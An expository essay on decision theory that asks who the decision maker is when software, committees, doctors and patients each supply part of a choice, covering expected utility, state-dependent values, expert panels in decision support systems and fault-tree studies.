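# Locating the decision maker when people and machines share a choice

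## What are the parts of a decision, and who is called the decision maker?

Decision theory studies how agents should choose, and how they do choose, without knowing for certain what each option will lead to. Mathematicians and statisticians such as Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and John von Neumann laid its foundations in the first half of the twentieth century. An applied branch followed in the 1960s, when Howard Raiffa at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford independently began to call their work "decision analysis". Its practitioners help managers, officials and physicians set out hard choices in formal terms and work through them.

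Theory and practice both assume a decision maker, the person, body or other component to which people attribute the choice. In the textbook account, the decision maker has a model of the situation, a set of options, values for the possible outcomes and degrees of confidence about what is true or will happen. In many real settings, these come from different places. For example, software estimates the chance that a patient is ill, a committee has already written the rule for when to treat, the patient has views about side effects, and a doctor signs the order. It is then unclear which of them made the choice, or whether any one of them did.

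### States, outcomes and the expected-utility formula

The usual formal treatment of a decision goes back to Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory and begins with a table. In the version in Thoma's *Decision Theory*, the rows list the actions open to the agent. The columns list the states of the world, which are the conditions outside the agent's control that matter to the choice, and exactly one of them holds. Each pair of an action and a state gives an outcome. The agent assigns each state a probability and each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome is.

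Suppose a patient arrives at a clinic with signs of a possible infection. The clinic can treat at once or send the patient home. The figures here are invented, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome in the table to 100 for the best.

| | Patient ill (probability 0.15) | Patient well (probability 0.85) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 90 | 80 | 81.5 |
| Send home | 0 | 100 | 85 |

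To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of the state that leads to it, and adds up the results. In symbols, for an action Aᵢ, states S₁ to Sₘ and outcomes Oᵢ₁ to Oᵢₘ:

EU(Aᵢ) = p(S₁)·u(Oᵢ₁) + p(S₂)·u(Oᵢ₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oᵢₘ)

Treating therefore comes to 0.15 × 90 + 0.85 × 80 = 81.5, and sending home to 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 100 = 85. According to expected utility theory, the agent should choose an action with the highest sum, so the agent should send the patient home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or fitting means to ends. Rival theories differ over matters such as risk aversion and probabilities too vague to express as single numbers, but the clinic example does not depend on those disputes.

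Treating becomes more attractive as illness becomes more likely, and medicine has a standard way of finding the point at which the two options tie, the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who is ill (here 90 − 0 = 90) and H the harm of treating one who is well (100 − 80 = 20). At the tie, the expected benefit p·B equals the expected harm (1 − p)·H. Solving for p gives the formula that Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, use:

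Pₜ = 1 / (1 + B/H)

For the clinic, this threshold is 1/(1 + 4.5), or about 0.18. Treating is the better option above that probability, and 0.15 is just below it.

Doctors may not actually choose like this. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, written cases of leukaemia and of pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) in which the ratio of benefit to harm varied. Fewer participants chose to treat as the threshold rose, as the model predicts. But a threshold that blended calculation with intuition and anticipated regret matched their answers better than the expected-utility threshold did, even though the researchers had explained the expected-utility rule to them beforehand. This was a small survey about hypothetical patients, and it tests the formula only as a description of behaviour.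 Thoma distinguishes that use from using the theory as a standard for judging actions, by which an action can be rational even if the agent never calculated anything. The formula similarly helps to locate a decision maker, because an observer can write out almost any choice as a table, however the people involved arrived at it, and ask where each entry came from.

### Four parts and a single owner

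In *Human Decision Making*, a chapter for the US National Research Council, Fischhoff treats it as essential to decision analysis that people can divide a problem into options, beliefs and values, assess these one at a time, and then recombine them into a recommendation. In *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling*, Agosta and Horton (2023) divide a model's variables in nearly the same way, into choices, uncertainties and values. They say this division is necessary and sufficient for formulating a model.

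The threefold division depends on somebody having already drawn up the table. Somebody had to decide that the states that matter are being ill and being well, and that the choice affects only the patient. The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) uses the term "decision frame" for the context that determines which uncertainties and alternatives are considered.

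A decision, including its frame, has four parts, and once these are settled, only arithmetic remains. Model formulation determines which states, events and causal links the decision takes into account. The choice set is the set of options the decision maker chooses from. Outcome valuation assigns utilities to the possible results, and confidence elicitation obtains the probabilities that a person or machine assigns to the states.

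Model formulation gets the least attention of the four in introductory examples, where the table is usually already filled in, but practitioners find it the hardest. Holtzman and Breese (1985) reported in *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty* that the most common difficulty is formulating a model, and seldom solving one. They observed that people are excellent at listing issues relevant to a decision but quite inept at picking out the few that are important to a particular decision maker. Savage's ideal was a table whose states and outcomes included everything the agent might care about, which he called a "grand world" problem. Real agents work with "small world" problems that lump many possibilities together, and the clinic's two-column table is a very small one. According to Thoma, the philosopher James Joyce holds that an agent may rationally rely on a small world to the extent that she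 has reason to believe she would reach the same answer in the grand world.

In the textbook account, one person supplies all four parts. Raiffa's 1968 book, quoted in the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, set out how an individual should choose in a way "consistent with personal basic judgments and preferences". Spradlin's *A Lexicon of Decision Making*, a glossary from the Decision Analysis Society, compares a decision to a cheque. The owner of the account signs the cheque, and the decision maker is likewise the person with authority over the resources. The analyst has a separate role. In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips (2025) draws on more than fifty years of this work and describes the analyst as a "process consultant" who helps an "accountable decision maker" build and explore a model, without telling that person what to do.

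The assumption is reasonable because the formula produces a recommendation, and a recommendation has to be for someone. Single ownership also doesn't require the decision maker to invent every number. Spradlin allows the probabilities to come from the decision maker or "his designated expert", and this was the practice from early on. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls collecting probabilities from design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. (Their estimates were overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time.) On this view, the decision maker may take any part of the decision from anyone, as long as he or she adopts it and takes responsibility for it.

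An early case of Phillips's shows how extensive this borrowing can be. The managing director of a British manufacturer wanted his board to decide whether to redesign the company's best-selling product, which had nearly killed a user. Over eleven months the board had rejected every proposal for a change. Phillips interviewed the sales, finance and production managers and used what they told him to draw a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and uncertain events. The managing director noticed that the tree left out the risk of a troubled launch, so Phillips added a branch. The managing director then guided his team to agreement on the probabilities. At the next meeting several directors disputed some of the figures, and a portable computer recalculated the tree with theirs. The old design came out ahead only if three of the directors' changes were correct at once, and no director believed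 all three. The board approved the new product.

By then the model had come from an analyst and several managers, the probabilities from a team, and the approval from a board. It is hard to identify one owner of all four parts among them. That hardly mattered here, because no single disputed figure could change the result.

### The clinic example with one part changed at a time

The clinic's choice is less secure. Sending the patient home wins by 3.5 points, but changing any one of the four parts can reverse the result. Each change below is made separately to the original table.

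The original model covers only the patient. Suppose that half of the ill patients sent home infect a relative, and that this outcome is worth −100. The zero point on a utility scale is arbitrary, so this figure means that the outcome is as far below an untreated illness as a well patient at home is above it. Sending an ill patient home is now worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−100) = −50, and the option as a whole falls to 0.15 × (−50) + 0.85 × 100 = 77.5. Treating, still at 81.5, is now better. By Joyce's standard, the original small world was too small. But the change is not purely one of model formulation, because the new outcome needed a value and the new causal link needed a probability. Whoever adds a link to the model therefore tends to supply some of the values and probabilities too.

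Adding an option has a larger effect. Suppose the clinic can also offer a quick test before deciding on treatment, and this option is worth 88 if the patient is ill and 97 if the patient is well. These values are slightly below the best entry in each column, to allow for delay and the occasional wrong result. The expected utility of testing is 0.15 × 88 + 0.85 × 97 = 95.65, more than ten points above either of the other options. Testing is the best option for any probability of infection between about 0.03 and 0.89, so it doesn't matter to the choice whether the true figure is 0.15 or 0.20. Fischhoff remarks that decision makers can choose only between the options they can think of. A doctor whose screen offers only the other two options may never consider testing.

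The best option can change when somebody else values the outcomes, even if the states, the options and the facts about the infection stay the same. A patient who would spend the next week worrying might value going home untreated and well at 90 instead of 100. The expected value of sending the patient home then falls to 0.85 × 90 = 76.5, and treating is again the better option. In the threshold model, the harm H of needless treatment halves from 20 to 10, so the threshold drops from 0.18 to 0.10.

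The remaining part is confidence. Suppose the utilities stay the same but the probability of infection rises from 0.15 to 0.20, a difference that could easily arise between two careful doctors. Treating now then has an expected utility of 0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 80 = 82, and sending the patient home has 80. A rise to 0.17 would not have changed the choice, which depends only on whether the estimate is above or below 0.18.

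An estimate of 0.20 supports treatment only in combination with a particular model, choice set and set of values, so a machine that reports 0.20 has not recommended treatment. Agosta and Horton describe salespeople who received a computed score for how likely each sale was to close. The salespeople could not tell whether a high score meant that they should leave the customer alone, because success was assured, or put in more effort. The score was a prediction from a model that did not include their possible actions.

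### The location problem

When a choice is as close as the clinic's, whoever or whatever supplies any one of the parts can determine the outcome. The parts may come from several sources, not all of them people. A software vendor may have fixed which states and causal links the model includes. A hospital protocol may list the permitted options. The patient may supply the values and a machine the probability, and a doctor may put all of it together and sign. Kaliardos and Hansman use the term "decision system" for a collection of components, often both people and automation, that process information and interact towards common objectives. The location problem is the question of where the decision maker is in such a system.

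Researchers have for some time considered giving machines more of a decision than the arithmetic. Holtzman and Breese described a pilot program, RACHEL, meant to help infertile couples select a medical treatment. The program chose one of several templates for the couple's preferences and filled it in with details of their case. It then built a probability model around the result and computed a recommendation, which the couple could question by altering the model. The preferences were the couple's own, but the machine and the people who wrote its templates did much of the model formulation.

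Written rules can contain part of the decision less visibly. For example, a protocol might tell doctors to treat whenever the probability of infection exceeds 0.10. It contains no utilities, yet by the threshold formula it is correct only if the benefit of treating the ill is nine times the harm of treating the well. A doctor who follows it will treat the patient above, whose probability is 0.15, and so apply the committee's valuation, perhaps without knowing that there was one. The origin of such numbers can also be unclear. For patients who have had a blood clot in a vein, many guidelines count a five-year risk of recurrence above 30 per cent as high and 3 per cent or less as low. Djulbegovic and colleagues note in a 2018 paper that it is not clear how anyone calculated these cut-offs.

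Raiffa's memoir records an early disagreement about where the parts of a decision should be carried out. In the mid-1960s William Schwartz, a chief of medicine he worked with, made his hospital rounds with a hand calculator and a group of students, all but drawing a decision tree for each patient. Raiffa preferred that specialists write reference books on treating whole categories of illness, with the trees in the appendixes. Both men wanted to improve decisions with the same formula, but Schwartz wanted the physician to formulate the problem at the bedside, while Raiffa wanted much of that work done before the patient arrived.

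The textbook definitions don't settle who the decision maker is in the clinic, because they pick out different parties. If the decision maker is the one with authority over the resources, as Spradlin has it, the hospital has a strong claim. If it is the one who is accountable, as in Phillips's account, the doctor does. Raiffa's decision maker is an individual who chooses by personal judgments and preferences, and there may be no such person here, since the preferences are the patient's and the machine estimates the probabilities. Djulbegovic and colleagues write of a "decision-maker (physician or patient)" without saying which, while Agosta and Horton let the term cover the person for whom the model was built, a class of users or an organisation. These conventions are reasonable for analysis, but they were not meant to tell an outsider who made a given choice.

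A system can arrive at an option that none of its members would have chosen, so the difficulty is not only about labels. Suppose the patient holds the revised values, with a threshold of 0.10, but privately thinks the chance of infection is only 0.05, and so would go home. The doctor holds the original values and believes the machine's 0.15, and would also send the patient home. A conscientious clinic might combine the patient's values with the machine's probability, and the formula would then favour treatment by 81.5 to 76.5. This result is easy to defend if the patient accepts the machine's estimate as better than a private guess. If the patient does not, the combined numbers favour treatment even though neither the patient's own numbers nor the doctor's do.

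Arguably, each supplier made a separate decision, and there is no single decision to locate. Powell (2026) leans toward this view in *What is a decision*. He finds no broadly accepted definition of the word, and his own list of types of decision includes choosing a model, setting a parameter and even deciding what to decide. On his usage, the vendor and the committee were both decision makers well before the patient fell ill. The best-known definition, Howard's "irrevocable allocation of resources", is much narrower. It would count only the moment when the clinic commits to treating the patient or sending them home, and the person acting at that moment may have supplied none of the parts. How much the difference between these definitions matters depends on whether each supplier could have settled its own part properly without knowing what the others had supplied.

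## When can the parts of a decision be settled separately?

The parts of a decision are separable when people can settle each one without knowing how anyone settled the others. Multiplying separately settled probabilities and utilities gives a sensible result only under certain conditions, even though the two seem separable because they enter the expected-utility formula as separate lists of numbers. The probability of a state must be the same whichever option the decision maker takes. An outcome must be worth the same in every state, or somebody must be able to measure the difference. Adding or removing an option must not change the probabilities or the values of the other options' outcomes. The states must also be described in enough detail that nobody needs further probabilities to value an outcome.

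The clinic with the possibly infected patient meets the condition on probabilities, because nothing the doctor does now can change whether the patient is already infected. A table with columns headed "ill next week" and "well next week" would not meet it, since treatment alters those chances. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) retells an example from the economist Jacques Drèze in which an archer bets on his own shots. If he stands to win $100 for a miss, he can miss on purpose, so his bets are poor evidence of how good a shot he thinks he is. A modeller can often avoid this problem by choosing states that the decision maker cannot influence, but the other conditions are harder to meet.

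### What Savage derived from choices

Savage's 1954 theorem is the classic attempt to derive both beliefs and values from a person's choices. His agent ranks acts, and an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. Treating the patient is an act, and so is a bet that pays £50 if the patient is ill.

Savage used bets of this kind to define what it means to think one event more likely than another. A doctor who would rather win £50 if the patient is well than if the patient is ill thinks "well" is more likely. To put a number on this belief, an observer can use a random draw with many equally likely outcomes, such as drawing one ticket from a bag of a hundred numbered tickets. If the doctor is indifferent between winning £50 if the patient is ill and winning it if one of fifteen specified tickets is drawn, the doctor's probability of illness is 0.15. Once the observer knows the probabilities,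 they can work out the doctor's utilities from which gambles the doctor would exchange for one another.

The method works only if the agent's choices are orderly in the way Savage's postulates describe. Some of the postulates are familiar consistency requirements: the agent can rank any two acts, the ranking never runs in a circle, and the ranking of two acts doesn't depend on states where both lead to the same outcome. The third and fourth postulates connect bets to beliefs. The third requires an agent who prefers one outcome to another to still prefer it given any event that matters at all to the agent's choices. The fourth requires an agent who would rather stake a prize on one event than on another to keep that preference whatever the prize is.

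Savage used these postulates to derive a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. The probability also appears to be unique.

That uniqueness depends on an assumption about values. If £50 were worth less to the doctor when the patient is ill, the doctor might bet on "well" for that reason alone, and the postulates do not exclude this. They guarantee that an observer can describe the agent with utilities that stay the same from state to state, and that only one probability fits such a description, but the description may be false. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls state-independent utility a tacit convention that the axioms do not imply. He concludes that the probabilities derived from choices, even when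 they exist, need not represent what the person believes.

The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld made the point in 1990 with two currencies. In a simplified version with invented figures, the only uncertainty is whether a dollar will buy 100 or 200 yen. An agent is indifferent between winning a dollar at the first rate and winning a dollar at the second, so an observer who treats a dollar as a constant prize infers that each rate has a probability of one half. But a prize of 100 yen is worth a dollar at the first rate and only half a dollar at the second, so the agent would rather win it at the first. An observer who treats the yen as constant therefore infers a probability of two thirds for the first rate. Both observers have followed Savage's method correctly, but they reach different "unique" probabilities because they assume that different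 prizes keep their value.

### Two doctors who always choose alike

The clinic's table has the same weakness. In the original version, the probability of infection was 0.15, treating scored 81.5 and sending the patient home scored 85. A second doctor could put the probability at 0.30, with values in the ill state half the first doctor's and values in the well state 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21, times the first doctor's.

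| | Patient ill (probability 0.30) | Patient well (probability 0.70) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 45 | 97.1 | 81.5 |
| Send home | 0 | 121.4 | 85 |

The scores are unchanged because each change in a probability cancels a change in the values beneath it. The quick test also scores 95.65 for both doctors, and any other option would likewise score the same for both. An observer therefore could not tell which doctor was which, however many choices they watched.

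Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out the general result. Take any other probability p′ that is above zero for every state, and replace each utility u(A, S) with

v(A, S) = u(A, S) · p(S) / p′(S)

Every act keeps the same expected utility. Adding a separate constant to each column, or multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, changes the expected utilities but not the ranking of the acts.

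When several pairs of beliefs and values fit the choices of one person acting alone, it may not matter which pair is correct. Every such pair predicts the same choices among the same acts, so an insurer who only wants to know which policy a customer will buy can use any of them. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) shows that a theory of choice does not need a separate probability. Its conditions amount to Savage's axioms without the fourth, and each outcome in each state gets a single number that combines belief and value.

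A decision system with several suppliers needs the probabilities and the values separately. Suppose the clinic takes its probability from the second doctor and its values from the first. Treating then scores 0.30 × 90 + 0.70 × 80 = 83, and sending the patient home scores 0.70 × 100 = 70. The clinic therefore treats, although either doctor alone would send the patient home. The first doctor treats when the probability is above 0.18 and the second when it is above 0.35. The clinic reaches a different decision because it compares the second doctor's estimate of 0.30 with the first doctor's threshold.

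### Experts with a stake in the answer

State-dependent values cause the most trouble when the person with the best information also cares about the result. Baccelli discusses a case from the economist Robert Aumann's letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and his wife wants his estimate of her chances before she decides. A decision theorist offers him bets on the result and tries to infer his beliefs from the bets he accepts.

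What the observer can learn from his bets depends on how he would react to her death. If he became more cautious about money, his bets would look inconsistent. For a prize of 100, he might rather bet on a one-in-ten event than on her death, which he thinks is 50% likely, but for a prize of 9 he would rather bet on her death. If he became ascetic and preferred less money to more, his choices would violate Savage's third postulate. In both cases the observer can at least tell from the choices that something is wrong.

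If he thinks she is as likely to die as to survive, but would enjoy money half as much after her death, he will bet as though survival were twice as likely as death. His choices will still satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so nothing will look wrong. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he would never pay anything for a bet on her death, and the observer would conclude that he thinks it impossible.

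Paying experts for accuracy doesn't remove the problem. The quadratic scoring rule, a popular method, pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Tsakas shows that even an expert who is indifferent to risk will report the true odds multiplied by the ratio of money's value in the two states. Mr Smith would maximise his expected utility by reporting a two-thirds probability of survival.

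Savage replied to Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". He suggested describing outcomes more fully, so that "$50 and the operation has failed" counts as a different outcome from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that the agent would then have to rank impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. The fuller description also rules out a common assumption in the economics of insurance, that the value of an outcome can vary with the state.

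### Remedies for state-dependent values

An observer can tell the two doctors apart by asking each to suppose that the chance of infection is known to be 0.25, and then to choose. The first doctor would treat, because 0.25 is above 0.18, and the second would send the patient home. Since the probability is given, their answers depend on their values and not on their own beliefs about the chance of infection. Once the observer knows their values, she can work out those beliefs from their real choices.

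In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) proposed a theory in which an agent's actual preferences must be consistent with preferences that assume a hypothetical probability distribution. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* later found that this method does not guarantee a unique subjective probability, because the hypothetical distribution is chosen arbitrarily. An earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. Their agent ranks lotteries over pairs of a state and an outcome, such as a 40 per cent chance of being ill and treated and a 60 per cent chance of being well and at home. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed a similar remedy, using imaginary acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state.

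These rankings come from what people say they prefer rather than from their choices. In Karni and Schmeidler's system, Mr Smith may have to say whether he prefers one prospect, with his wife likely to live, to another, with her likely to die. Baccelli points out that nobody ever chooses between prospects that presuppose conflicting beliefs, because people act on the beliefs they have. Baccelli thinks any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way. An observer who does so can learn more, but has to trust what people say about situations they will never face.

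Other methods use only real bets. Karni (1999) designed one such experiment in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, but according to Tsakas, its estimates approach the person's true beliefs only as the payments grow without limit. Tsakas's method adds a second uncertain event, a proxy, in which the person has no stake once the original question has been answered.

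In his example, a man is paralysed, and his wife's belief about his recovery is hard to measure because money would be worth more to her if he recovered. He joins a drug trial, and she knows that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. An experimenter asks her how likely it is that he got the drug, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he does not. She has no reason to shade these answers, since once his health is known she does not care which pill he took. Suppose she answers 0.80 and 0.40. If r is her overall probability of recovery, then

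0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.50

and so r = 0.25. The chance that he recovers on the placebo is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. As half of all cases are placebo cases, her probability of recovery without the drug is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10, which is the belief that the experimenter wanted.

The method needs only two answers, but it also needs assumptions that no bet can test. The wife must be indifferent to the pill, accept the even odds and believe that the placebo does nothing. Tsakas compares this to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. Choices alone still do not identify the belief, so his method doesn't refute Baccelli. The designer of a decision system who wants probabilities from a person with a stake in the result needs a way to separate those probabilities from the person's values.

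### Small worlds

Savage also saw a problem with relying on small worlds such as the clinic's two-column table. Each outcome in a small world is really a gamble over everything that world leaves out. An entry in the table is correct only if it equals the average value of the finer outcomes it groups together, weighted by their probabilities within that group.

In an earlier version of the clinic's model, which took relatives into account, half of the ill patients sent home infected someone, an outcome worth −100. A two-column table could have given the right answer if whoever filled it in had valued "ill and sent home" at −50, the average of 0 and −100. The committee that entered 0 in effect assumed that transmission never happens. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the correct entry is −10, and sending the patient home still scores higher than treating, at 83.5 to 81.5. Above a rate of about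 23 per cent, treating scores higher. A coarse model can therefore reverse the recommendation, and the person who values its outcomes needs a probability that is not in the table.

Savage also found that a small world can satisfy all his postulates and still yield the wrong probability. Suppose an observer tries to measure a patient's belief about the infection with a holiday as the prize. The patient would be fit to enjoy it with probability 0.4 if ill and 0.8 if well. If the patient's real probability of illness is 0.15, a bet on illness is worth 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 of an enjoyable holiday, and a bet on being well is worth 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The observer infers a probability of illness of 0.06/0.74, or about 0.08, because the small world treats the holiday as a constant prize when its value varies with the state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane recognised this as their currency problem again.

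### Menus and new options

A choice between two options can also depend on what other options are available. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon when the waiter offers salmon or steak. The waiter then returns to say that the kitchen also has snails and frogs' legs. The diner wants neither, but switches to steak. He prefers steak in a good restaurant but doesn't trust a bad one to cook it, and he takes snails as a sign of a good one. His switch looks irrational if the extra dishes are treated only as options he would never order, but they also raise his estimate of the chance that the steak will be cooked well.

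The same thing could happen in a clinic. Suppose the hospital orders rapid tests for the infection only during outbreaks, and a doctor learns that it has ordered them but that the kits have run out for the day. The doctor raises the estimated probability of infection from 0.15 to 0.20 and now treats the patient. The unavailable test reversed the choice between the other two options because its presence on the list was evidence of an outbreak.

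In Amartya Sen's examples, the menu changes values instead. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. The second apple gives the guest no new information about apples, but it means that taking one no longer deprives somebody else. Likewise, a doctor may feel worse about an untreated infection if a test that would have caught it was available but not used.

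Both cases fit the formula if the diner's probabilities take the menu into account and the guest's table lists "taking the last apple" as a separate outcome. But this makes the parts of the decision less separate, because whoever supplies the probabilities or the values must now know the choice set. A committee therefore cannot draw up the list of options after the others have finished their work.

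People can also discover new possibilities after everyone has supplied a part. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013, which they call "reverse Bayesianism". When a person becomes aware of a new state, the probabilities of the old states fall, but the ratios between them stay the same. If the clinic's doctor realises that the patient may have an unfamiliar allergy and gives it a probability of 0.10, the other 0.90 is divided in the old ratio of 15 to 85, so infection falls to 0.135 and being well to 0.765. The doctor still has to decide how much probability the allergy should get, because the rule doesn't determine it.

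A new option has a different effect in their theory, because a state has to specify what every option would lead to. Once a test is available, "ill" splits into two states, one where the test would find the infection and one where it would miss it. The doctor has to divide the 0.15 between them, but the total stays the same. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) covers discoveries about outcomes as well as states. Its six axioms lead to rules for revising both utilities and probabilities.

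If the ratios between the old probabilities hold, a clinic can keep using old estimates after the model grows, so confidence can be partly settled apart from model formulation. The ratios will not always hold, because the doctor may realise that most of the cases he had put down to infection were really allergies. The probability of infection should then fall by a much larger proportion than the probability of being well, and the old estimate needs to go back to whoever supplied it.

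### Separate panels and one decision centre

After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, European governments responded in different, often conflicting ways. Several institutes then began to build a common decision support system for nuclear emergencies, called RODOS. It linked models of the release of radioactive material, its spread through the air and its effects on people, animals and plants. Different groups of scientists had built these models to work independently. In practice, each model discarded the uncertainty in its results by passing only a list of averages to the next.

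*Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (Smith, Barons and Leonelli, 2015) sets out conditions under which expert panels can each supply part of a model to one decision centre. Each panel is responsible for its own variables and reports selected probabilities or averages. The centre uses these to calculate an expected utility for every policy.

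Everyone involved first has to agree on the qualitative shape of the problem. They need policy consensus, which is agreement on the policies that the centre might consider. They also need utility consensus, which is agreement on the class of utility functions, including which consequences count and how their values combine. Finally, they need structural consensus, which is agreement on the variables and on which of them are relevant to which others. Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017) add in *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* that the members must agree on who is expert in what, and that each panel must be ready to adopt the designated experts' beliefs as its own.

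Their example is whether to increase, reduce or maintain the number of Warwickshire pupils eligible for free school meals. Doctors and public health experts would report on health, teachers on educational attainment, sociologists on social cohesion, and politicians and policymakers on cost. If the centre also agrees to add up the values of the four results, each panel can supply the utility function for its own area as well as the probabilities. The panels therefore work alone only after joint discussion has settled the choice set, the model's structure and the form of the valuation.

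Smith and colleagues call a system "adequate" if the centre can use what the panels deliver to calculate one unambiguous score for each policy under any of the agreed utility functions. The system is "sound" if it is adequate and one person could coherently hold all the panels' beliefs. They call this imagined person a "supraBayesian", a virtual owner of the beliefs in the system, who accepts the agreed structure and adopts each panel's judgments as her own.

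The simplest example has one panel of experts on food contamination and another on quality control. The public is exposed when food is contaminated and the controls fail to catch it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first panel puts the chance of contamination at 0.10 and the second expects the controls to miss 30 per cent of contaminated batches. If the panels' uncertainties are independent, the chance of exposure is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, and the system is adequate. But suppose the second panel reports only that the controls fail on 20 per cent of all batches. The chance of exposure could then be anything from 0, if the controls never fail on contaminated food, to 0.10, if they always do, so the centre cannot calculate a score even if both panels are right.

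The numbers the panels must report also depend on the utility function. If contamination and control failures cause separate losses that are added together, the centre needs only the average chance of each. If only exposure matters, it needs to know how the two are related. The panels therefore cannot know which numbers to report until the utility function is agreed.

A system can produce a clear score and still be unsound. In another version of the example, the two panels learn from the same sample of 100 items. Each sees only the results for its own variable and estimates a probability of one half. The centre multiplies the two and gets 0.25 for the chance of exposure. But contamination and control failure occurred together in only 5 of the 100 items, so someone who saw the whole table would estimate about 0.05. If a recall cost 10 and an exposure 100, the centre would order a recall at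 0.25 but not at 0.05. Each panel read its own results correctly, but dividing the table removed the information about how often the two problems occurred together.

New evidence can cause similar trouble. Bad management at a factory might make both contamination and control failures more likely, so news about one should change the estimate of the other. If the panel that gets the news updates alone, the other panel's estimate will be out of date. Smith and colleagues observe that such a system appears coherent until the evidence is seen, so a check made before any data arrive would not reveal the fault.

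Barons, Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK*, consider flooding, which can disrupt both the production and the distribution of food. If two panels each made their own flood forecast, the forecasts might conflict, so Barons and colleagues recommend giving flood risk to a third panel, whose probabilities the other two would use. Their food model is a proof of concept. It shows that a team can build such a system, but not that councils make better decisions with one.

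Smith and colleagues also propose rules on which evidence may enter the system. They compare these rules to the Cochrane reviews in medicine, which filter out studies of doubtful quality, but the rules are also meant to keep the panels independent. A panel may therefore have to leave out evidence it finds convincing. For example, an unpublished study might convince the radiation experts that others have greatly exaggerated the cancer risk from Chernobyl. The centre could not defend using the study until other scientists had accepted it, so the official probability would differ from the experts' own.

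The clinic has made few of these arrangements. Its software vendor, protocol committee, doctor and patient never met to agree whether infected relatives count or whether testing is an option.

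## What happens when the parts cannot be kept apart?

People could have settled in a meeting whether relatives count and whether the clinic offers the test, but they would not have learned how much the numbers depend on how people ask for them. Agreeing on the structure and the form of the utility function settles the logic of a decision, but the doctor still estimates a probability while looking at a list of causes that someone else wrote, and the patient still works out what an outcome is worth while answering a question that someone else chose.

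### Branches missing from a model

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure, such as a leak of radioactive waste, and branches into the events that could cause it. Engineers use it to estimate the chance of failures too rare to count. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) points out that somebody has to determine the structure of the problem, relying on educated intuition, before engineers can calculate anything.

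The same three psychologists had already tested whether the structure affects the probabilities. In *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), students considered 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many delays came from each cause on a tree. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, and a last one for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The psychologists warned everyone in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

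Leaving a cause off a diagram does not make it rarer, so the share for "all other problems" should have grown by the share the full-tree group had assigned to the missing branches. The researchers also repeated the test with professional mechanics.

| Who answered, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
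| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.468 |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 0.078 | 0.227 | 0.611 |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 0.060 | 0.215 | 0.441 |

People assigned most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. In the first student group, for example, the battery's share rose from 0.264 to 0.432. A second study found the same pattern, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start.

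The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That is slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the probability they should have moved to "other", while the students who saw the same pruned tree moved about 16 per cent. But the mechanics still misplaced more than half of the missing probability, and only 13 of them saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one.

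It is less clear why this happens. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate three explanations. People may fail to think of causes that nobody shows them (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and file an ignition fault under "battery" when there is no ignition branch (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and left out only rare causes (credibility). Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the cover story was, and separately observed which causes people could think of themselves. The credibility explanation would make the students more reasonable than they look, because they would be treating the tree as evidence, as the diner in the unfamiliar restaurant treated the snails. For a designer, the consequence is the same under all three explanations, because the person who draws the model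 influences the probabilities even when someone else supplies them.

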